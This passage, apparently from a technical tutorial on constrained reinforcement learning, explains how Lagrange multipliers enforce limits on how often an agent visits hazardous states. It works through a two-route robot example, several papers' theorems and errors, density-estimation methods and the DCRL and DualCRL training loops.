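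The multiplier is also the return gained per unit increase in the limit. In the two-route example, raising the limit from 0.09 to 0.10 increases the return by 3.33 × 0.01 ≈ 0.033. The table shows the optimum for several limits.

| Limit on ρ(U) | Probability of short route | Return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | any value from 3.33 up |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.33 |
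| 0.9 | 1 | 8 | any value from 0 to 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The limits 0.09 and 0.45 have the same multiplier, so they lead to the same modified reward, although the second allows five times as many visits. A large multiplier therefore indicates that the hazard is profitable, not that the limit is strict. At a limit of 0.9, the bound is tight but its multiplier can be 0, because the robot would not visit U more often even without the bound.

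The value function for the modified reward differs from the return the robot earns. At the optimum with a limit of 0.09, V(start) is 5 and the return is 5.3. The difference is the multiplier times the limit, 3.33 × 0.09 = 0.3. Anyone who monitors the learned values during training should expect such a gap.

A limit on the total density over a region U produces a single multiplier, which training subtracts from the reward in every state of U. Separate limits can produce different penalties for different states. Suppose U has two cells, both reached at step 1. The route through cell 1 is worth 8, the route through cell 2 is worth 7, and the long route is worth 5. If the two densities together may be at most 0.09, the robot uses the whole allowance on cell 1 and earns 5.3. The penalty is 3.33 in both cells, so the route through cell 2 is worth only 4 after the penalty. If each cell has its own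 limit of 0.045, the robot uses each unsafe route 5% of the time and earns 5.25. The penalties are then 3.33 and 2.22, which reduce the value of both routes to 5.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes the penalty weight from gradients instead of learning it separately. It removes from the reward gradient the component along the cost gradient. In the two-route example, the return changes by 3 per unit of p and the cost by 0.9, so the weight is again 3.33.

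### What the theorems guarantee

Qin and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the density problem and the value problem with the modified reward are duals. If both problems are feasible and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions hold, the two share the same optimal policy. Here, the KKT conditions require the policy to respect every bound and the multipliers to satisfy complementary slackness.

The proof compares the optimal policy π for the modified reward with any other policy π′ that respects the bounds. By definition, π gets at least as much modified reward as π′. Wherever there is a penalty, π is exactly at the upper bound, so it incurs at least as much penalty as π′. Wherever there is a bonus, π is exactly at the lower bound, so it receives no more bonus than π′. Therefore π must also get at least as much of the original reward as π′.

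The argument depends on the KKT conditions because, at a multiplier of 3.33, every value of p in the two-route example is optimal for the modified reward. Only p = 0.1 meets all the conditions. For example, p = 1 breaks the bound, and p = 0 respects it but violates complementary slackness by leaving the allowance unused when the multiplier is positive. Qin and colleagues are right that standard reinforcement learning can solve the penalised problem, but the solution it finds may not solve the bounded problem.

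De Cooman and Suykens reach a similar result by nesting two problems. The inner problem evaluates a fixed policy under the modified reward, and the outer problem searches for the best policy. The solution of the nested problem is the optimal policy for the MDP with density bounds (their Theorem 6). The derivation assumes finitely many states and actions, a positive starting probability in every state, and a feasible set of bounds. The theorem covers bounds on state-action pairs, and lemmas in the appendix cover bounds on states.

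For a fixed policy with an upper bound on U, the inner problem minimises the return plus the multiplier times the unused allowance. If the policy breaks the bound, the unused allowance is negative and the result falls towards minus infinity as the multiplier grows, so the outer search rejects the policy. If the policy meets the bound exactly, every multiplier gives the same result. With p = 0.1, the inner problem gives 5.3 whether the multiplier is 0 or 50. The outer problem settles the multiplier at 3.33, because at any other value one route would score higher and the robot could gain by changing p.

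Their Proposition 2 is the corresponding complementary slackness result. For a policy that satisfies all the bounds, the optimal modified reward differs from the original only for state-action pairs whose density is exactly at a bound.

### When the bounds are infeasible

Suppose someone closes the long route, so that every run has to pass through U. The density ρ(U) is then always 0.9, and no policy can meet the limit of 0.09. For a multiplier σ, the start is worth 8 − 0.9σ, and the ceiling from the dual problem is

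8 − 0.9σ + 0.09σ = 8 − 0.81σ.

A larger multiplier always lowers the ceiling further, so there is no best value and σ grows without limit. De Cooman and Suykens note that the same happens with any infeasible set of bounds. If two bounds are feasible separately but conflict, both multipliers grow. For the wet doorway that leads to a goal, the penalty at the doorway and the bonus at the goal both keep rising.

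When a policy breaks a feasible bound, the inner problem of De Cooman and Suykens also diverges for that policy, but the multiplier's growth is useful. The higher penalty makes the policy less attractive until the agent changes its behaviour, and the multiplier can then stop growing.

For a single feasible bound, we can calculate in advance how large the optimal multiplier could be. Take any policy that stays below the limit by a margin ζ. The best permitted return is at least that policy's return plus σζ, because at the optimal multiplier it equals the largest value that any policy can reach in the penalised problem, counting the allowance. Therefore

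σ ≤ (best permitted return − return of the safer policy) / ζ.

In the original two-route example, the long route has a return of 5 and a margin of 0.09, so the ceiling on σ is (5.3 − 5)/0.09 = 3.33, which equals the multiplier. Before training, the designer doesn't know the best permitted return (5.3), but can use the best return without the limit (8), which gives a looser ceiling of (8 − 5)/0.09 = 33.3. The ceiling rises as the margin shrinks, so a barely feasible limit can have a very large multiplier. With a limit of 0, no policy has any margin, so the table has no largest multiplier for that case.

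### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A greedy policy always picks an action with the highest Q value. At the optimal multiplier, both routes have a Q value of 5, so nothing in the Q function makes the policy take the short route exactly 10% of the time. Always taking the short route gives a density of 0.9 in U, ten times the limit. Always taking the long route is safe but earns 5 instead of 5.3. Choosing evenly between tied actions, as De Cooman and Suykens's formula for value-based learning does, gives a density of 0.45, still five times the limit.

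De Cooman and Suykens overlook this in a summary remark, which says that policies greedy for the optimal adjusted values solve the constrained problem and that policies that break a constraint can no longer be greedy. The two-route example contradicts both statements. Their theorems prove only that the optimal policy is greedy, which does not make every greedy policy optimal. Elsewhere they correctly warn that value-based learning gives a deterministic policy, while the optimal constrained policy may be random. They recommend actor-critic methods, which learn the action probabilities separately from the values, unless the designer knows that a deterministic policy is enough.

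Milosevic and Scherf give a similar warning for a wider class of problems with nonlinear objectives and constraints. Unmodified Q-learning does not work on these problems because the Bellman optimality equation does not describe the policy that solves the constrained problem.

The choice of algorithm therefore matters, because some algorithms learn only a single action for each state. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which Qin and colleagues suggest as one way to solve the penalised problem, is one of these. In the two-route example, it could represent only the policies with p = 0 and p = 1. A tiny change in the multiplier would switch it from one to the other, which is one reason primal-dual training can oscillate.

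An optimal policy usually needs little randomness. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the set of permitted densities, where each binding bound adds at most one action to those a deterministic policy would use. With one binding limit on a region total, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. If 100 separate cells each have a binding limit, an optimal policy may need up to 100 extra actions.

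Sometimes the randomness comes from the environment. If the robot starts at a random position on a line, a fixed rule can send it through U from the 10% of positions nearest the short route, and around U from the rest. The overall density is then the same as with a coin toss at a single starting point. Deterministic policies can therefore work well in continuous problems with varied starts, even though they fail in the two-route example.

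### A sign error in the printed MDP algorithm

Anyone who implements the algorithm for MDPs in Chen and Ames should check one sign. The paper maximises reward under an upper limit on the density, but computes the value function with

V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹ (Rπ + σ),

where Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the current policy, Rπ is the vector of expected rewards and σ is the vector of non-negative multipliers. The same plus sign appears in the paper's Lagrangian, in its value problem for fixed multipliers and in its version for several MDPs. For an upper bound in a maximisation problem, the last factor should be (Rπ − σ).

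With the printed sign, exceeding a limit makes the state more attractive. In the two-route example, a robot that starts by always taking the short route exceeds the limit by 0.81, so the multiplier rises. The short route is then worth 8 + 0.9σ, so the robot keeps taking it. The multiplier grows in every round, and the loop never ends, because its stopping rule requires the density to be within the limit.

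The plus sign is correct in Chen and Ames's continuous control problems, where the aim is to minimise a cost, so hazardous states should have a higher cost. It is also correct in a version of the MDP algorithm that minimises cost, which their traffic example requires.

The printed update of the multiplier also lacks "max" before its braces. It should take the larger of 0 and the updated value, as the paper's algorithm for continuous systems does. The policy update omits σ(s) when comparing the actions available in s, which is harmless because the penalty is the same for all of them.

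The two-route example is a quick test of an implementation. With the multiplier held at 5, the short route should be worth 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and the robot should choose the long one. If the penalty has the wrong sign, the program will value the short route at 12.5 instead.

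## Estimating how often the agent visits each state

Adjusting a multiplier requires knowing how far d(s) or D(U) is above or below its limit under the current policy. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute this value exactly by solving the flow equation, as we did for the two-state chain. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate it from recorded runs. Counting visits is enough for a finite set of states or for a region total. Separate limits at every point of a continuous space require a density estimate, which is harder to get right.

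### Counting visits

Qin and colleagues use the following rule for discrete states. Start with ρ(s) = 0 everywhere. Then go through N recorded episodes and, each time the agent is in state s at step j, add γʲ/N to ρ(s). Here are two short episodes of the robot on the dry floor F and the wet patch H, with γ = 0.9:

| Step | Weight | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | F | F |
| 1 | 0.9 | F | H |
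| 2 | 0.81 | H | F |
| 3 | 0.729 | F | F |

For the patch, ρ(H) = (0.81 + 0.9)/2 = 0.855, and for the floor, ρ(F) = (2.629 + 2.539)/2 = 2.584. Multiplying by 1−γ gives d(H) ≈ 0.086 and d(F) ≈ 0.258.

These two densities add up to 0.344 instead of 1 because the episodes stop after four steps. Later steps would have contributed the missing 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Stopping after T steps loses a share γᵀ of the total, so on average the count is too low, and a violation of an upper limit can go unnoticed. Runs should therefore be long enough to make γᵀ small compared with the limit. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.001, it takes 917 steps to bring γᵀ down to 0.0001. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) use the same count, with the factor 1−γ included, to train agents to explore as widely as possible under a constraint. In their analysis,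 the necessary run length grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

When an episode ends, the designer must decide whether to count the final state once or as if the agent stayed there forever. Suppose a robot falls into a pit at step 20 and the episode ends there. At γ = 0.99, counting the pit once gives it a density of 0.01 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.008. If the simulator instead kept the robot in the pit forever, the density would be 0.82. In the grid world of Wolf and colleagues, the tile where episodes end has an estimated density of almost zero under every method they tried. Code that stores only state-action pairs can miss the final state, because the agent takes no action there, and a crash that ends the episode would then never be counted.

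The same rule also works for a region total in a continuous space:

D(U) ≈ ((1−γ)/N) × (the sum of γʲ over all recorded steps inside U).

This only requires checking whether each recorded state lies in U. That is a strong practical reason to bound the region total, because most of the difficulties below come from estimating the density at individual points.

### Kernel estimates and the edge of the hazard

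In a continuous space, a robot almost never visits exactly the same point twice, so counting visits to a point is useless. Kernel density estimation spreads each visit over a small neighbourhood instead. With sᵢⱼ for the state at step j of episode i, Qin and colleagues compute

ρ(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ γʲ K_h(s − sᵢⱼ).

The kernel K_h is a non-negative bump that integrates to 1, and its width depends on the bandwidth h. The result is a density per unit of length, area or volume, so it can exceed 1, and any limit on it has units. For example, a limit of 5 per metre is the same as 0.05 per centimetre.

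Chen and Ames also have a more accurate method, which follows each path backwards through the known equations of motion. But the number of differential equations to solve grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The computing time for the kernel estimate grows only with the number of simulated runs, and it needs a simulator but no explicit model. They use the Epanechnikov kernel,

K_h(u) = (3/(4h)) (1 − u²/h²) for |u| ≤ h, and 0 otherwise,

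and multiply one such kernel per variable when the state has several.

They chose it because it is exactly zero beyond a distance h. A Gaussian kernel, or bell curve, is positive everywhere, so the estimated density inside the hazard would be positive even if the robot stayed far away. If the limit is 0, as in their absolute safety constraint, training would never meet its stopping condition and the multiplier would keep growing. This problem arises only when the limit is exactly 0. Qin and colleagues list the Gaussian among the usable kernels, and De Cooman and Suykens apply one to the last 5,000 states of their pendulum, with a small positive limit.

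Estimates made with the Epanechnikov kernel can still include visits that never happened. Suppose the hazard covers everything to the right of x = 0 on a line, and the robot always waits 10 cm to the left of the edge. It never enters the hazard, so the true D(U) is 0. The table shows the share of the robot's time that each kernel assigns to the hazard.

| Bandwidth h | Epanechnikov | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
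| 5 cm | 0% | 2.3% |
| 10 cm | 0% | 15.9% |
| 20 cm | 15.6% | 30.9% |
| 40 cm | 31.6% | 40.1% |

The bandwidth is the half-width of the Epanechnikov kernel but the standard deviation of the Gaussian, so equal bandwidths do not give equal smoothing. Smoothing can also underestimate time in the hazard. If the robot waits 10 cm inside the hazard, an Epanechnikov kernel with h = 20 cm assigns 15.6% of that time to positions outside it.

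Such a false violation can do more than make the robot slightly too cautious. Training raises the penalty inside the hazard, but the robot never goes there, so the penalty doesn't affect its reward or behaviour. The estimate stays above the limit, and the multiplier keeps growing as if the limit were infeasible. When the limit applies to the total for the region, counting the recorded states inside U avoids the problem. For limits at individual points, the bandwidth should be smaller than the distance the robot can reasonably keep from the edge of U.

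A very small bandwidth causes the opposite problem. Suppose 100 equally weighted samples include one inside the hazard. That sample produces a peak of 0.75 per metre with h = 1 cm, but only 0.0375 per metre with h = 20 cm. If the limit is 0.1 per metre, the same samples break it at the smaller bandwidth and satisfy it at the larger one. The region total is 0.01 in both cases, provided the sample is far enough from the edge.

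The amount of data a kernel estimate needs for a given accuracy also grows very quickly with the number of state variables, although the computing time does not, as Chen and Ames correctly point out. Suppose 5,000 samples are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the kernel reaches 0.1 in each direction. On average, it covers 1,000 samples in one dimension, 200 in two, and 0.3 in six. The motor in one of Qin and colleagues' tasks has six state variables, but their limit concerns only its temperature, so estimating the density over temperature alone is enough. Designers can use this shortcut whenever a few variables define the hazard.

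### Fitting a density model

De Cooman and Suykens suggest kernels for small state spaces and trained density models for larger ones. One option is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves. Another is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, which keeps the density computable. Both can be fitted by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

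L(θ) = −(average of log d(s; θ) over the sampled states),

so the model assigns high density to the places where the agent has been.

Wolf and colleagues estimate how often the agent visits each state in their continuous tasks with a mixture of 16 Gaussians. They fit only the density over states, then multiply it by the known policy π(a|s) to get the density over state-action pairs. They call occupancy estimation "the main bottleneck" in moving to continuous spaces.

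The estimator comes from *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), which proves that about m/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of parameters and ε is the absolute error summed over all states and actions. This bound does not depend on the number of states, so the method can scale to large state spaces. However, the guarantee assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true density exactly. A Gaussian mixture cannot do this for a robot that never enters the hazard, because the mixture's density is positive everywhere.

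Fitting a model is also an inefficient way to estimate the total for a single region. A mixture of 16 Gaussians over four variables has 239 free parameters. To get D(U) within 0.0005, ε must be about 0.001, so the guarantee requires roughly 239 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the true total is 0.001, counting reaches a standard error of 0.0005 with about 4,000 independent draws from the discounted density. The 239 million figure is for the worst case, and a fitted mixture may need far fewer samples in practice.

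Maximum likelihood also puts little weight on rare states. Suppose the agent spends 0.1% of its time in the hazard, and an otherwise perfect model estimates 0.2%. The average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0003 per sample. A model can therefore fit the data almost perfectly and still be off by a factor of two in the one region that has a limit, so its total probability for U is worth comparing with a direct count.

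### Data from earlier policies

Qin and colleagues collect new episodes after each policy update, so their estimate describes the current policy. De Cooman and Suykens sample from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that can contain steps taken under many earlier policies, although their theory assumes the samples come from the current policy.

In the two-state chain, a policy that steps onto the patch with probability 0.2 has d(H) ≈ 0.153, and one that does so with probability 0.058 meets the limit of 0.05. If half of the buffer comes from each, the estimate is about 0.10, so training would keep raising the penalty even after the policy meets the limit. If the policy has recently become less safe, the old data make the estimate too low. Using only the most recent states lets the estimate adjust faster but leaves fewer samples. The random actions added for exploration may also take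 the agent into the hazard more often than the final policy would.

Replay data can also have the wrong time weighting. De Cooman and Suykens treat the states in the buffer as draws from the discounted density, but a buffer that stores every step and samples them evenly gives the plain share of time. Suppose the robot touches the patch once in each 200-step episode, and γ = 0.99:

| Step of the visit | Plain share of time | Discounted density |
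|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 190 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |

With a limit of 0.006, sampling all steps equally would make the robot that touches the patch at step 1 appear to be within the limit, although its discounted density is well over it. Storing the step number with each state and weighting the sample by γʲ fixes this. Wolf and colleagues print their likelihood formula with equal weights, but their description of one experiment refers to a discounted version, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which weighting the code uses.

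Ratio estimators reweight old data instead of discarding it. They estimate w(s,a), the density of a state-action pair under the current policy divided by its density in the data. The weighted share of samples inside U then gives D(U). If all the data came from the policy with d(H) ≈ 0.153 and the current policy has d(H) = 0.05, each sample on the patch should get a weight of about 0.33 and each sample on the floor about 1.12.

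The flow equation makes it possible to find these weights without knowing either density. For any function f of state and action, the correct weights satisfy

average over the data of w(s,a) [f(s,a) − γ f(s′,a′)] = (1−γ) × (average of f at the start),

where s′ is the recorded next state and the current policy chooses a′ and the first action. DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2019, turns this condition into an optimisation problem. It does not need to know which policies produced the data, so it suits a mixed buffer. Qin and colleagues mention it as another way to estimate their density.

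Reweighting cannot recover visits to states that the data do not cover. If the current policy has found a way into the hazard that no earlier policy used, the buffer has no samples there to reweight. States with very few samples are also a problem. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-rank MDPs with Density Features*, point out that density estimates have additive errors, while coverage depends on ratios. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for a density of 0.3, but it is ten times the true value for a density of 0.0001. They explain that such errors can easily grow exponentially without strong assumptions, and they developed techniques to prevent this in MDPs whose transition matrix has a simple factored form.

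### Rare visits and the safety paradox

Even with fresh, correctly weighted data, a strict limit is hard to enforce because visits are too rare to estimate well from a small batch. Suppose at most 1% of runs may touch the patch, each time at step 100. At γ = 0.99, this corresponds to the earlier limit of 0.000037. If the robot touches the patch in 2% of runs, a batch of 100 runs has a 13% chance of containing no visits, and training would then lower the penalty on a policy that visits the patch twice as often as allowed. At the permitted 1%, about 10,000 runs are needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the limit.

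Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this shortage can undermine safety, a problem they call the safety paradox. As a policy gets safer, its data contain fewer violations, so the learned estimate of which states are safe gets worse and misleads the next policy update.

Their analysis concerns the function F(x) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation. F is 1 at a violation and close to 0 when violations are far off. If we estimate F(x) by averaging γᴺ over K independent runs from x, the expected relative error is at most

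|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a safer policy has a larger σ. "Safer" here means less likely to move closer to a violation at each step.

A random walk, which Yang and colleagues also use, makes this concrete. Let the hazard be 10 squares to the right, and let γ = 0.99 and K = 100. A robot that steps right with probability 0.9, and otherwise left, takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the hazard, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The error bound is about 0.35%. If it steps right with probability 0.6, the mean is 50 steps, the standard deviation is 35 and the bound is about 24%. (The paper's own calculation multiplies the variance for one square by the square of the distance. Since the times for the separate squares are independent, the correct factor is the distance itself. The variance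 still grows as the robot gets safer, but more slowly than the paper states.)

The theorems show that an upper bound on the error rises, but the error itself may not. The bound is also loose, because the actual error shrinks as K grows but the bound's second term does not. In the random walk, the actual error does rise, but only from about 0.2% to 2%. A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume the robot eventually reaches a violation and, at each step, is at least as likely to approach the hazard as not. They therefore don't cover a policy that reliably stays away from the hazard, which is what the designer wants.

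Experiments by Yang and colleagues give more direct support. They trained agents in 14 simulated environments, with and without a second policy that seeks out violations. Adding this policy made the share of violations in the replay data about ten times higher in most environments, up from less than 1% in nearly all of them. In the four environments where they measured the learned safety function's errors, the errors were also more tightly concentrated around zero with the second policy. In a task where a point robot must reach a goal, the average number of unsafe steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the return hardly changed (26.5 and 25.8).

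Part of this result applies to density bounds. Yang and colleagues extend their argument informally to the expected discounted number of violations. With a cost of 1 inside U, this number averaged over the starting states is ρ(U), so its relative error should also grow as visits become rarer. But the multiplier update uses the difference between the density and the limit, so its accuracy depends on the absolute error. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error is 0.003 at D(U) = 0.1 and 0.0003 at D(U) = 0.001. The relative error rises from 3% to 32%, while the absolute error falls to about a tenth. For a fixed limit, a safer policy therefore makes the count more accurate for the update, but accuracy becomes a problem when the limit itself is tiny.

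A positive limit also weakens the vicious circle. If visits fall well below the limit, the multiplier falls too, and the agent returns to rewarding but hazardous states, which provides new samples. The shortage of samples is a bigger problem for the Q function, which has to learn from a few visits how the penalty affects nearby actions.

A second policy that seeks violations can help with the Q function, but including its data uncorrected in the density count would make the main policy look far more dangerous than it is. Yang and colleagues correct such data by multiplying, step by step, the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. These products can shrink towards zero. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003. They therefore keep the two policies similar by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ.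 When they raised that limit from 5 to 10, the average normalised cost over eight environments rose from 0.003 to 0.060. For a density bound, it is simpler to count only the main policy's runs and use the second policy's data for the Q function alone. The second policy's extra violations are acceptable only in a simulator, which is the setting Yang and colleagues intend.

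## Running the training loop

Primal-dual training improves the policy on the penalised reward, estimates how often that policy visits each state, and adjusts the multipliers according to how far the policy breaks the bounds. DCRL finishes each of these steps before starting the next, while DualCRL makes a small update to all three for every batch of data.

### DCRL, one round at a time

The algorithm of Qin and colleagues works as follows:

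1. Start with a random policy, set the penalty σ₊(s) and the bonus σ₋(s) to 0 in every state, and record some episodes.
2. In the recorded data, replace each reward r with r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
3. Use a standard reinforcement learning method to find the best policy for this modified reward.
4. Record new episodes with the new policy.
5. Estimate the density ρ(s) from these episodes.
6. Update σ₊(s) ← max(0, σ₊(s) + α(ρ(s) − ρmax(s))) and σ₋(s) ← max(0, σ₋(s) + α(ρmin(s) − ρ(s))) in every state.
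7. Stop if the policy respects every bound and every positive multiplier belongs to a bound that the policy meets exactly. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Step 6 is called dual ascent, and α is its step size. For step 3, Qin and colleagues suggest DDPG or TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization). TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. It learns from episodes run with the current policy, so using it in step 3 requires collecting more episodes while the multipliers stay fixed.

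In the two-route example, the penalty starts at 0, so the first policy always takes the short route. This policy's density in U is 0.9 and the limit is 0.09, so each round adds 0.81α to the penalty. The robot switches to the long route once the penalty exceeds 3.33. Its density in U is then 0, so the penalty falls by 0.09α per round until the robot switches back to the short route.

| Step size α | Rounds on the short route | Penalty at the switch | Rounds on the long route |
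|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 3.40 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.05 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.10 | 6 |

Qin and colleagues report occasional violations in the first iterations, as we should expect when every penalty starts at 0. A designer can start with a high penalty instead, but it takes a long time to come down. With α = 1 and a starting penalty of 10, the robot takes the long route for 75 rounds.

The robot in the table never meets the conditions in step 7, because a policy that always picks the same route can't use the short one in exactly 10% of runs. Estimated densities never match a limit exactly either, so the stopping rule needs a tolerance. A good rule can apply this tolerance to the sum of σ₊(s)(ρmax(s) − ρ(s)) over the bounded states. If the policy respects the bounds and is optimal for the penalised reward, its return is below the best permitted return by at most this sum. With α = 1, the first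 safe policy has a return of 5 and a sum of 4.05 × 0.09 ≈ 0.36, so the best permitted return is at most 5.36, and its true value is 5.3.

Chen and Ames also use a tolerance in their continuous control algorithm, but they multiply the penalty by the excess density, max(0, ρ − ρmax), instead of the unused allowance. The excess is 0 for every policy within the limit, so their algorithm stops at the first safe policy, however cautious it is. In the two-route example, it would stop at a return of 5. The difference disappears when the limit is 0, because no allowance can go unused.

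Dual ascent is much faster than searching for multipliers at random. Qin and colleagues compared the two on a delivery network in which vans had to visit every service point with a minimum frequency. The random method, a cross-entropy search, draws many sets of multipliers, trains a policy for each, and then draws new sets close to those with the fewest violations. With 10 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, the search took 164 seconds and dual ascent took 1.35. With 100 points and a minimum of 0.5, the search found no solution in 600 seconds, while dual ascent found one in 154. Dual ascent has an advantage because it uses the measured violation at each point to decide which multipliers to change and by how much.

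### Storing the multipliers

When there are finitely many states, σ₊ and σ₋ are vectors with one entry per state. In a continuous space, Qin and colleagues choose a set of sample points, apply the update at each one, and interpolate linearly between them.

Interpolating the penalty between sample points can penalise safe positions. Suppose the sample points are 10 cm apart and the hazard begins at 15 cm. If the penalty is 0 at 10 cm and 4 at 20 cm, a robot at 12 cm receives a penalty of 0.8 per step, although it is on dry floor. Chen and Ames avoid this by multiplying the penalty by an indicator that is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside.

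Widely spaced points can also miss a violation. If the density estimate uses an Epanechnikov kernel with a half-width of 2 cm, a robot waiting at 25 cm adds nothing to the estimates at 20 cm and 30 cm, so the penalty doesn't rise. The spacing should therefore be no larger than the kernel's half-width.

A full grid over the state variables soon becomes too large. With 50 points per variable, six variables need about 15.6 billion multipliers. A limit that depends on only one variable, such as the temperature of a motor, needs 50, and a limit on how often the agent visits the region as a whole needs only one.

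### DualCRL, one batch at a time

De Cooman and Suykens train four models together: a critic q(s,a) that estimates the Q function, an actor that represents the policy, a density model d̂(s), and the reward modifications. After collecting some initial experience in a replay buffer, they repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer.
2. Move the critic's prediction q(s,a) towards a target y.
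3. Change the actor so that it chooses actions with higher q in the sampled states.
4. Fit the density model to the sampled states.
5. Change the penalties and bonuses by a gradient step on the reward loss.

With an upper limit on the density of s, the target is

y = r − σ₊(s) + γ q′(s′,a′),

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy in s′. The function q′ is the target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly to keep learning stable. The value-based version has no actor and uses the highest q′ over all actions in s′.

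This target omits the hazard penalty if an episode ends as soon as the agent enters the hazard, because no recorded step starts there. If s′ is such a final state, the target should be r − σ₊(s) − γσ₊(s′), which counts one visit to s′.

The buffer should hold the original reward, and the program should subtract the current penalty each time it draws a sample, because a stored penalty soon goes out of date. In De Cooman and Suykens's pendulum task, the buffer holds 50,000 steps, which is as long as the whole training run, so a penalty stored at the start would still be there at the end. Suppose the penalty in the two-route example has risen steadily from 0 to 4. The average stored penalty is then 2, which makes the short route worth 8 − 0.9 × 2 = 6.2, so the robot keeps taking it. With the current penalty of 4, the short route is worth 4.4, and the robot would choose the long one.

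### The reward loss and its gradient

De Cooman and Suykens print the reward loss for limits on state-action pairs. For an upper limit b(s) on a state, the same derivation gives

L = average over the batch of σ₊(s) (b(s)/d̂(s) − 1).

Suppose there is a separate σ₊(s) for each state, and the batch comes from the current policy's visitation density. A sampled state is then s with probability d(s), so the expected gradient with respect to σ₊(s) is

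d(s) (b(s)/d̂(s) − 1) = b(s) − d(s), if d̂(s) = d(s).

The gradient is the limit minus the density. Gradient descent subtracts it, so with a learning rate η the expected update is

σ₊(s) ← σ₊(s) + η(d(s) − b(s)),

which is dual ascent again. In the two-state chain with p = 0.2 and a limit of 0.05, a batch of 32 contains the patch 4.9 times on average. Each occurrence contributes (0.05/0.153 − 1)/32 ≈ −0.021 to the gradient. Together they contribute −0.103, which is 0.05 − 0.153.

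The sign of the update depends only on the estimate d̂(s), so the penalty settles where d̂(s) equals the limit, even if the true density is different. Dividing by d̂(s) also makes the updates erratic in rarely visited states. With a limit of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.0001, one occurrence of the state in a batch of 32 lowers the penalty by 15.6η. A minimum value for d̂(s), set below the limit, reduces these jumps without changing the update's sign.

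A state that is missing from the batch adds nothing to the loss, so its penalty gets no direct update. If the state appears occasionally, the larger steps on those occasions make up for the missed updates. But if the agent stops visiting the state altogether, the penalty should fall at a rate of ηb(s), while the sampled gradient is always 0. In the two-route example, a penalty that has reached 4.05 stays there once the old visits to U have left the buffer, and the return remains 5 instead of 5.3.

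DCRL avoids this problem because it updates every state in each round. De Cooman and Suykens rule the problem out in theory by assuming that runs can start in any state, and they call for sufficient exploration when that assumption doesn't hold. With a table of states, it is simpler to apply the update η(d̂(s) − b(s)) to every bounded state, including those outside the batch. With a neural network, we can draw points evenly from the unsafe region and use the average of σ₊(s)(b(s) − d̂(s)) as the loss.

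### Keeping the penalties non-negative

For a table of penalties, De Cooman and Suykens set any negative result to 0 after each update. For a neural network, they suggest a softplus function in the last layer, which turns the network's raw output x into

σ₊ = log(1 + eˣ).

This is positive for every x. It is about 3.05 at x = 3, 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.007 at x = −5. A new network with outputs close to 0 therefore starts with a penalty of about 0.69 in every state, including the safe ones, unless the program multiplies the penalty by an indicator for the bounded states.

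Softplus also makes small penalties slow to grow again. Its slope scales both the gradient with respect to x and the change in the penalty that results from a change in x. With plain gradient steps on x, the same violation therefore raises the penalty about 20,000 times more slowly at x = −5 than at x = 3. If the agent stays within the limit for a long time and then starts to break it, the penalty may barely rise. Keeping x above about −2 limits this delay but also keeps the penalty above about 0.13.

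*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that gradient steps on a network's weights are not true dual ascent, because the network distorts the size of the update. It also warns that a network can generalise too far and penalise safe states near a hazard. An indicator removes the penalty from states outside the marked region, but the network can still generalise wrongly between states inside that region.

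*BEE* (2026), a method for training robots in the real world with human corrections, still has this design. It uses dual ascent to train a state-dependent multiplier with a softplus output.

### Choosing the parts

An actor-critic method is the safer choice, because the best permitted policy may need to randomise.

If the limit applies to a region total, the loop needs only one multiplier:

σ ← max(0, σ + η(D̂(U) − b)),

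where b is the limit on the total and D̂(U) is a discounted count from recent runs of the current policy. This version needs no density model and no division by a small estimate. The penalty also falls correctly when the agent stops visiting U. A single batch is too small for the count, however. At a limit of 0.001, a batch of 32 states from a policy exactly at the limit contains no unsafe state 97% of the time.

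A single multiplier also makes it practical to learn two critics, one for the original reward and one for future visits to U. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the actor on the reward advantage minus σ times the visit advantage, where an action's advantage is the amount by which its expected total exceeds the policy's average in that state. In the two-route example, the critics learn that the short route is worth 8 points and 0.9 visits. If σ rises from 3 to 4, the penalised value changes from 5.3 to 4.4 at once, whereas a single critic trained on the penalised reward has to relearn it. With separate limits on many states, this method would need a critic for each limit, so a single critic is usually more practical.

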